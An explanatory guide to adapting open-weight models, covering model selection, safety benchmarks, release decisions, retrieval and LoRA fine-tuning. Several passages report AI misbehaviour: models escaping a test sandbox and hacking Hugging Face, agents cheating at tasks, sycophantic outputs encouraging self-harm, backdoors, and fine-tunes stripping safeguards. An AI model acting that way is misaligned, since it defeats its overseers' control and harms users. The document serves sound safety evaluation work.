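# Adapting open foundation models to a specific use, and testing them in sandboxes before release

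## Open foundation models and the work of adapting them

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are language models, which take in text (often images and sound too) and produce text. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the model as a file of numbers that anyone can download. An organisation with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it for a particular job and release it to users without telling the company that made it. If a hospital built a chatbot for its patients this way, the company's safety tests would have been done on the original model, which would differ somewhat from the retrained one that patients use.

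### How a maker builds a model

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as the learned parameters that are added to a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. The architecture sets the order of the calculations in which the weights are used. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

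Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and compares that forecast with the token that actually follows. It then nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. In symbols, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

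$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. After trillions of tokens the model has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but all it does is continue text. Given a patient's question, it may well produce four more questions, since web pages often list questions together.

Instruction training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. The maker trains the model further on examples of requests with good answers, then usually has it generate answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training applies the same methods to dangerous requests. For example, the maker rewards the model for declining to help with a poisoning and for still answering an innocent question about poisons. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it can change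 a model a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's newest model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training.

All of these stages change the same weights. A typical model has no separate safety component that a later user could leave untouched, so further training on harmless material can accidentally weaken its refusals. This effect is called safety drift.

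A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. Makers save many during training and sometimes publish more than one, such as the model straight after pretraining and the same model after instruction and safety training. Deployers who train the model further produce new checkpoints. Even two checkpoints an hour of training apart can behave differently, so a test result for one may not hold for the next.

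### What open weights permit

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The usual alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), where the customer's software sends text to the maker's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay with the maker. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read 258 research papers that needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model to run on smaller machines and continuing its pretraining on new text. Examining a model's internals mostly needed the weights too, as did fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data. Some makers sell fine-tuning through an API, but with limited options. Only prompting worked equally well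 either way, and it was almost the only use in the papers on closed models. The sample covers published research from 2019 to 2024, so it is better evidence of what weights make possible than of what businesses do with them.

Open models also let users control which version they run. The maker of a closed model can withdraw an old version, and Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can then reproduce results obtained with it. A hospital that has downloaded an open model's checkpoint can keep it indefinitely and rerun last year's tests on it.

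The same permanence also has drawbacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, stresses that nobody can recall weights after release and that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards built into them. Even when a deployer acts in good faith, a maker that later finds a flaw can publish a corrected model but cannot repair the copy running in the hospital.

"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open-source", although people often use the two interchangeably. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system comes with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Its terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)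 examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information about the data. Mozilla campaigns for open source, which if anything makes the finding more credible. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as fully open, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all of it. Half of the ten most-used models carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, according to its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, but the licence alone does not make them open-source AI.

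Without the training data, someone adapting a model cannot check whether the model was trained on the questions in a public test, or which harmful requests its safety training covered.

### Why organisations adapt open models

Cost is the most common reason given. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) quotes a software founder who compares using a frontier model for routine work to "chartering a jet to cross the street". The head of DevRev, a support-software company, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models reach almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks. That claim calls for some caution because DevRev designed the benchmark and sells to enterprises. The underlying point is still plausible, since a chatbot that answers questions from a hospital's own leaflets does not need a model that can do research mathematics.

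Privacy is another reason to use an open model. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in a 2024 report that open weights let people use a model without passing data to a third party. For patient records, that may be reason enough. Open models can also be adapted for languages and trades too small to interest a large company. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

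Adoption of open models has grown quickly, though estimates vary by source. Gillin cites figures from the hosting company Vercel in which open-weight models rose from 7% of the traffic through its gateway in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The Open Source Initiative's post from the same summer gives open models 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. Vercel's figures cover only requests sent through its gateway, so they omit models that organizations such as hospitals run on their own hardware.

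Downloading a model is also much easier than running one well. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Respondents most often named infrastructure costs (27%) and security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%) as obstacles, and 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models. A team that runs a model itself avoids the maker's API fee but takes over work the maker would otherwise do, including testing.

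### The open models of late 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its mixture-of-experts design routes each piece of text through only a fraction of the network. The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Others include GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

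How far open models trail the best closed models depends on how the gap is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

| Model | Index score | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, Anthropic) | 368 | none |
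| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days |

Other measurements show a similar or somewhat longer lag. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its own index. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months as of October. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely explanation is that public questions, or similar ones, end up in training data. If so, published scores overstate the abilities of open models, and a deployer learns more from a private test written for its own task.

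Also, most deployers will not run the leading models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any single graphics processor has. Mozilla estimated in September that the best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one processor was 23 points below it. A hospital with modest hardware is therefore using a noticeably weaker model than the three-month figure suggests, though it may be adequate for the hospital's leaflets.

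### Who does what, and in what order

Several organisations share responsibility for an adapted model. The maker trains and publishes the starting model, the released version that others build on, and decides what goes into its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before publishing. The deployer, here the hospital, changes the model and puts it into use. It is responsible for the whole adapted model, which includes the new weights and the instructions, retrieved documents and filters around them. A third-party tester that works for neither organisation looks for problems they have missed.

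Makers often hire outside testers too. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how four organisations probed Inkling before release, one of them for its handling of users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The company also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. That is sensible to establish, but it doesn't show whether a version of Inkling retrained on discharge letters is fit to talk to patients, which only the hospital is in a position to assess.

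The hospital works in roughly this order. It chooses a starting model and reads what the maker has disclosed about its safety. It adapts the model, perhaps by fine-tuning, perhaps only with instructions and documents. It measures what the adaptation improved and what it made worse, and fixes what got worse. Then it tests the system in isolation, where the chatbot can book imaginary patients into a copy of the appointments system, and invites outside testers to attack it. Someone with the authority to block the release decides whether it goes ahead. If the system fails at any point, the hospital goes back a step or two, and it must repeat much of the testing for a new checkpoint or a rewritten set of instructions.

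### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers and regulators mean different things when they talk about testing AI in a sandbox. To an engineer, a sandbox is a sealed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching real systems or data. "Isolated test environment" is a less ambiguous name. These environments can fail to contain a model. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that OpenAI models being tested internally in July 2026 broke out of an offline sandbox, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days.

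Regulators use "sandbox" to mean a supervised scheme in which companies have their systems tested under agreed terms, such as Singapore's programme pairing deployers with outside testers. "Testing programme" is a more accurate name, because such schemes may not involve a sealed environment, and joining one does not contain a model that misbehaves.

### Bugs, safety issues and refusals

A bug is a failure of the system to do its job. A safety issue is behaviour that causes harm or helps someone to cause it. If the hospital's chatbot tells a patient that the blood-test clinic closes at four when it closes at five, that is a bug, and the patient is annoyed. If a user asks how to give a relative a fatal dose of a heart drug without arousing suspicion, and the chatbot replies with a clear and accurate method, it has answered the question correctly but has a grave safety issue.

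Some wrong answers are also dangerous. Suppose a parent asks a hospital's chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The hospital's leaflet allows 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 180 milligrams, but the chatbot answers 1,800. Testing can easily miss this kind of error. A test of harmful requests will not include the question, because the question is harmless, and an accuracy test will count the answer as one error, the same as getting the clinic's closing time wrong. To catch such errors, the hospital has to decide in advance which wrong answers could injure someone and count those separately.

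The basic measure of whether a model declines harmful requests is its refusal rate, the share of them that it turns down. A model that declines everything would score 100%, so testers also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. One of Thinking Machines Lab's evaluations pairs harmful prompts with benign look-alikes in 17 languages. If a chatbot declines 190 of 200 harmful requests and 60 of their 200 harmless look-alikes, its refusal rate is 95% and its over-refusal rate is 30%. A hospital might worry more about the over-refusal rate, since a parent who asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler may have a child who has just swallowed some.

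## Choosing a starting model and reading its safety record

The hospital's choice of starting model limits what it can do later. Fine-tuning can teach a model the hospital's procedures and tone, but it is a poor way to add a language the model barely knows, and it may not remove a fault that somebody planted in the files. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is the main example here because its maker published test scores and its reasons for releasing the weights.

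### What to check before adapting anything

Overall rankings are a weak guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the maker's short description of the smaller of its two models, gives Inkling-Small 40 points on a general index and Inkling 41. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Inkling-Small scored 20.6% and Inkling 43.9%. The smaller model would appeal to a hospital with little hardware, since a compressed version fits on a single top-end processor. Its poor recall may not matter while the chatbot answers from leaflets it has just looked up, but it matters a lot when a patient asks about something the leaflets leave out and the model answers from memory.

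An average score can also hide weak performance in some languages. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the languages as "English, general multilingual support", and the company warns that quality may be uneven in languages that were scarce in the training data. If many of the hospital's patients write in Somali, staff who speak it should put a few hundred realistic questions to each candidate model. Some should be harmful requests, because a model that refuses them in English may not refuse them in Somali.

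The licence determines whether the hospital may use the model at all. Inkling's is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. Some makers write their own terms, which limit who may use the model or for what. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* awards up to 6 points for availability, including the licence, and up to 12 for what the maker discloses about training data and methods. Reading the two parts separately is useful because a model can be free to use while its maker discloses almost nothing about its training data.

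The origin of the files matters because anyone can upload a copy. One independent copy of *Inkling* on Hugging Face carries a notice that Thinking Machines Lab has not endorsed it, and identifies the exact revision of the official files it came from. This is good practice, but many uploads don't follow it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also point out that open models often pass through several people or organisations, any of which could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The hospital should download the files from the maker's own account, record the revision, and keep a cryptographic hash of each file so that it can later prove nothing has changed.

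The hospital might reasonably start from somebody else's medical fine-tune of Inkling, but Thinking Machines Lab's safety tests cover only the original model. Training data can also link one model to another. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used material generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Inkling could have picked up some of Kimi's behavior as a result, though this doesn't make it a copy of Kimi.

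Finally, the hospital needs to know which version produced the published scores. Inkling comes as a full checkpoint, which needs at least 2 terabytes of processor memory, and a compressed one, which needs 600 gigabytes. The page for the compressed one, Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, also reports Inkling's evaluation results, at an effort setting of 0.99. If the hospital runs the compressed version at a lower setting to save money, it should treat those scores as a rough guide and repeat the evaluations.

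### What makers test before an open release

A maker who intends to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do without its refusals, as well as how often it refuses, because an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away.

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open models and leading closed ones on tests of dangerous capability. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", a danger threshold in its safety policy. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have raised biological capability slightly,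 but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

"Worst case" here means the worst that one expert team managed with 2025 methods. People with better methods can try again on the same weights in 2028, and the comparison with o3 does not affect what they can achieve.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar exercise on Inkling as part of a wider assessment of whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. The ecosystem means everyone who would have to cope with misuse, such as organisations that must patch their software or catch an attack in progress. To assess the model's safety, the company tested knowledge of weapons and hacking, ordinary misuse (including by a model equipped with tools), and harmful requests in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other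 open models. Versions retrained to comply with harmful requests offered no new help with weapons or hacking tasks. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

In response to the second question, the company proposed staged release. A maker could first give a limited group access through an API, so that defenders can find weaknesses early. It could then open monitored access to the public, and later let customers fine-tune the model on the maker's servers, where it can still watch for misuse and cut people off. It would release the weights last, and only if the evidence supported doing so. Thinking Machines Lab sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage. It did not specify what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.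 Inkling's release had little visible staging. Outside testers had early access, but the full weights went online on launch day, 15 July. The company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing that model, and published them on 30 July.

Both companies relied on a comparison with existing open models. This is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker gains little from a model no more dangerous than one already available. It works less well for a long series of releases, because if each is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, twenty of them can add up to a large increase that no single assessment would have stopped. OpenAI's comparison with o3 offers some protection against this, since it ties the result to a fixed threshold.

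### What public comparisons show about open models

Deployers used to have little safety information besides the makers' own reports. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that makers who published safety results mostly chose a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. According to a count they cited, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks. Deployers now have more sources to choose from, and three organisations launched public safety comparisons in the first three days of December 2026 alone.

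One of these is the Safety Index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines four public evaluations with one the company built to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreaks are used. Each model receives both harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with extra weight on refusals.

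A single score of this kind can hide differences that matter to a deployer. Suppose the index were a weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 86.7, the same as a model that refused 82% and answered 96%. The hospital might well prefer the second, but it would have to look at the two components to tell them apart.

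Artificial Analysis also tests open and closed models under different conditions. It runs open models on its own machines without safety filters, and reaches closed models through their makers' services, which may include filters. The results for open models fairly reflect what a determined misuser would encounter, but they can understate how safe an open model would be in a product with added filters. The first version of the index leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, on the grounds that the right answer in those areas depends on judgement or context, so a hospital has to test privacy itself.

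The index includes a version of FORTRESS, a test with an adversarial part and a benign part. In July, Thinking Machines published scores on the original FORTRESS and on StrongREJECT, an older set of harmful requests. The figures below come from the Inkling card, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Weights | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
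| Inkling | open | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 98.0% | 65.2% | 98.0% |

The models score almost the same on StrongREJECT, so a maker who quotes only that kind of test gives a deployer no reason to choose its model over another. Scores on FORTRESS differ widely. Closed models got the two best scores on its adversarial part, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also closed, did worse than the open models Inkling, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5 scored highest but also refused many harmless requests. These models are no longer the newest, and the spread among the open ones is more informative than any single model's rank.

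That spread makes sweeping statements about the safety of open models hard to defend. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* called open models "far behind" on safety, with GLM-5.2 as its example. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

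A chatbot that can act, for example by booking appointments, needs a different kind of test. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技), describes one published on 3 December by Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times in an offline sandbox, with other models as judges. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, a newer relative of Inkling, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way, so the ranking doesn't show whether open models are worse.

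Arena also counted how many requests got through at least once in five tries. For M3.1 Flash the figure was 68.3%. If every attempt at every request had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the share would be

$$1-(1-p)^5 = 1-(1-0.442)^5 \approx 95\%.$$

The lower figure means that the model's failures cluster. It declines some requests nearly every time and grants others nearly every time. A deployer can identify the requests the model usually fails on by repeating each test, but not from an average over single attempts.

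In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, a model refused only after it had already used a tool. A test that checks only the final message would count these cases as successes. If the hospital's chatbot cancels another patient's appointment and then refuses the request, the refusal does not restore the appointment.

The third December launch was the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour and keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. In Gray Swan's November contest, members of the public tried to break 24 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A closed model can also be a bad choice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, reports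 a rate of 62.8% for Google's closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some indices grade companies instead of models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked Z.ai, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all of which have published open weights, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because they disclosed less. Such a grade helps the hospital guess whether a company will answer questions or announce a flaw, but it gives little information about a particular checkpoint.

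MLCommons, an industry consortium, bases the grades in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* on artificial single prompts rather than longer conversations, and compares each system with other available models. Even for the right checkpoint, a good grade therefore means only that the system looks no riskier than those models on the hazards tested. The system may still not be safe enough for patients.

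### Why nobody can take a release back

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could take down the official page, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work. A developer also can't monitor what people do with these copies, because the requests never reach its servers.

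Outside filters do not solve this. A filter is a separate program that blocks user requests or model answers that look harmful. Makers can publish one alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it switched off. Safeguards inside the weights take more effort to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them. Makers can therefore realistically aim only to make removal harder.

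One way to do that is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less dangerous knowledge to unlock. The survey reports that filtering out a whole scientific domain has made some models much less knowledgeable about biological weapons, although an attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Filtering does little for simpler tendencies such as refusal, which a hospital relies on when a patient asks for help with suicide.

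The hospital has one advantage over the maker in that its patients get a chat window rather than the weights, so they cannot switch off a filter on the hospital's server. But the downloaded weights don't include any filters the maker runs on its own hosted service, so the hospital has to choose and install its own.

### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about the weakness of safeguards comes from models whose weights they could access. Thinking Machines Lab points to two findings that required such access: refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, and safety training is concentrated in the first few words of an answer. Casper and colleagues, whose survey is mostly about the dangers of open models, also credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Developers can also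 use open weights to build safeguards, as OpenAI did when it turned gpt-oss into models that check content against a written safety policy.

Local control is the other large benefit. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) writes for the security company Cisco Talos that increasingly restrictive hosted models hamper teams responding to live attacks, while the attackers face no such restrictions. Cisco sells security products, but the complaint is easy to believe because analysing malicious code looks much like writing it. A hospital could have the same problem if the maker of a hosted model suddenly tightened its rules on drug questions, whereas a hospital running its own copy decides when the model's behaviour changes.

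People who accept all of this can still disagree about the strongest models, largely because they disagree about whether a given ability helps defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines Lab itself calls the net effect on security uncertain. A model that can find flaws in hospital software helps whoever gets to a flaw first, and hospitals are slow to patch. The benefits are easier to defend for a model no more dangerous than those already public. The hospital's own download changes this balance very little, because the weights are public either way.

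### The model the maker tested and the model patients use

All the evidence above describes particular released models under particular conditions. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did retrain their models to find out what a malicious expert could achieve, but neither measured the safety drift that a well-meaning hospital might cause by retraining a model for its own use.

Safety scores don't carry over reliably even between closely related models. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS and Inkling-Small scored 71.6%, though the same company trained both and published them two weeks apart. A fine-tuned Inkling could score above or below either figure.

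Thinking Machines tells deployers to run their own evaluations for their own use, language and patients. It also advises against medical use without "additional fine-tuning, domain-specific validation, and human oversight". A hospital that follows this advice will fine-tune Inkling before using it with patients, so the scores in the card will be for the original model rather than the one the hospital uses.

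## The ways to adapt a model

Many deployers can get most of what they want from an open model without changing any weights. A team can rewrite its instructions to the model in an afternoon, and the checkpoint stays as its maker tested it. Each round of training produces a new checkpoint with its own faults, so it makes sense to try methods that leave the weights alone first, and train only for what they can't fix.

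Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, cards and fees. The bank has downloaded an open-weight, 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions. It also has 900 help pages and 40,000 transcripts of chats between customers and staff.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the deployer puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the customer. The bank might use it to tell the model to answer in at most three sentences, to hand the conversation to a person when a customer reports fraud, and never to quote an interest rate from memory. The prompt can also include a few sample exchanges for the model to imitate (few-shot prompting).

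None of this changes the model's weights. The main added work when the model runs is processing extra text. A 1,500-token prompt at the start of 20,000 conversations a day adds 30 million tokens daily, though serving software can reuse much of the computation across conversations.

A system prompt is the right choice when the model can already do the job and only needs instructions on how the bank wants it done. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the choice, order and relevance of the sample exchanges in a prompt can change performance substantially, so the bank should test the prompt again even after swapping two of them. The model may also not follow the prompt, so the bank should use ordinary software to enforce any rule that must never fail, such as a limit on transfers.

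### Retrieval of documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents to read when a question arrives. The bank first cuts its help pages into short passages. A small embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks about overdraft fees, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the five or ten closest passages and pastes them into the prompt. The main model then writes its answer from this prompt, with no change to its weights.

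This method suits facts that change. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes an experiment with a chat assistant for live events, whose catalogue changed between rounds of data collection. The researchers chose retrieval because, unlike fine-tuning, it let them update the catalogue without retraining and inspect which entries the software had found. Retrieval does make the prompt longer and the reply slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests putting the whole collection into the prompt if it fits, but 900 help pages would make a very long prompt.

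Retrieval moves much of the risk of error into the search step. If the search finds the wrong text, the model will "faithfully quote the wrong passage" (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). Outdated documents are a particularly common cause of this error, since last year's fee table closely resembles this year's. In tests for *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, search models returned outdated material more than half the time.

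Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. When a model answered a question correctly unaided, they repeated the question with the outdated document in the prompt. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. This is worrying for the bank because "answer only from the documents" is a standard instruction for keeping a model from relying on memory. A stronger model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.5 went wrong on 74 of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly without the document.

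Putting dates on the documents helped only a little. Stating when the old guidance stopped applying worked much better. With that statement, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 reversals tested. The largest Llama model switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less. Because the bank's model is small, the bank should delete superseded pages from the collection and add explicit end dates to any it has to keep. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends strict version control for the collection and a full test of the system after each update, even though the model hasn't changed.

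### The bank's choice between retrieval and fine-tuning

Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), researchers at the carmaker BMW, compared retrieval and fine-tuning in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*. They tested two OpenAI models and two Llama models as released, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both methods, using questions from car manuals and internal defect reports. Retrieval consistently gave more correct answers than fine-tuning, and with retrieval the open models performed about as well as the closed ones.

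The design probably favoured retrieval somewhat. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single passage in the collection, so there was always a right passage to find. The bank's customers, however, will sometimes ask about things no help page covers.

The researchers also worked out what a correct answer costs once people's time counts. Their formula is

$$C = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1-R(1-S)},$$

where $S$ is the chance that an answer is right, $G$ the cost of generating it, $V$ the cost of a person checking it, $H$ the cost of doing the work by hand, and $R$ the chance that the user tries again after a wrong answer. They set $V$ at 10 cents and $H$ at one dollar. If generation costs one cent and users retry half the time, a system that is right 50% of the time costs 48 cents per solved question, and one that is right 90% of the time costs 17 cents. Accuracy therefore matters far more than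 the price of a longer prompt. One unadapted model did so badly on the defect reports that it cost $1.43 per solved question, more than having a person do the whole job.

Fine-tuning itself was cheap. Sturm and colleagues estimated the computing cost at $11.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and $2.96 for the 3-billion one. But it had a side effect, visible in the average length of answers about the car manuals, in tokens:

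| Model | As released | Fine-tuned | With retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 166 | 26 | 55 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 159 | 26 | 59 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 233 | 19 | 88 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 207 | 20 | 51 | 22 |

The reference answers in this dataset averaged 15 tokens, and the fine-tuned models evidently learned to be almost as brief. Answers this short are fine for a question about tyre pressure, but a reply to a customer who disputes a charge needs to be longer than twenty tokens.

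The bank uses retrieval for fees, rates and opening hours. For a customer's balance, the model can request a lookup in the bank's own database. After a month of trials, the assistant is still slow to hand over fraud reports and still answers simple questions with long lists. Rewriting the prompt hasn't fixed either fault. Retrieval wouldn't help, because both faults are habits and the model isn't missing any facts, so the bank fine-tunes it on a few thousand good transcripts. The training examples include the retrieved passages so that the model practises answering from them.

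### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers, here customers' messages and staff members' replies. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss is usually computed only on the reply.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, because the program has to store several extra numbers for each weight it trains. Most deployers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them:

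$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's original weight matrices, a grid of numbers that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. $W'$ is the version the adapted model uses. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is a small number that the deployer chooses. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$, which at rank 16 multiplies $BA$ by two.

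Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 of its numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many.

The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. $A$ reduces the 4,096 inputs to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those numbers to the 4,096 outputs. At rank 1, the correction can respond to only one pattern in the input, and it always moves the output along the same line. Rank 16 allows sixteen such patterns, each with its own line.

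Before training, $B$ contains only zeros and $A$ contains random numbers, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the deployer can add the correction to $W$ permanently, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original, or keep it in a separate file called an adapter. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The bank could keep one copy of its model and load separate adapters for cards and mortgages, though it would have to test each combination.

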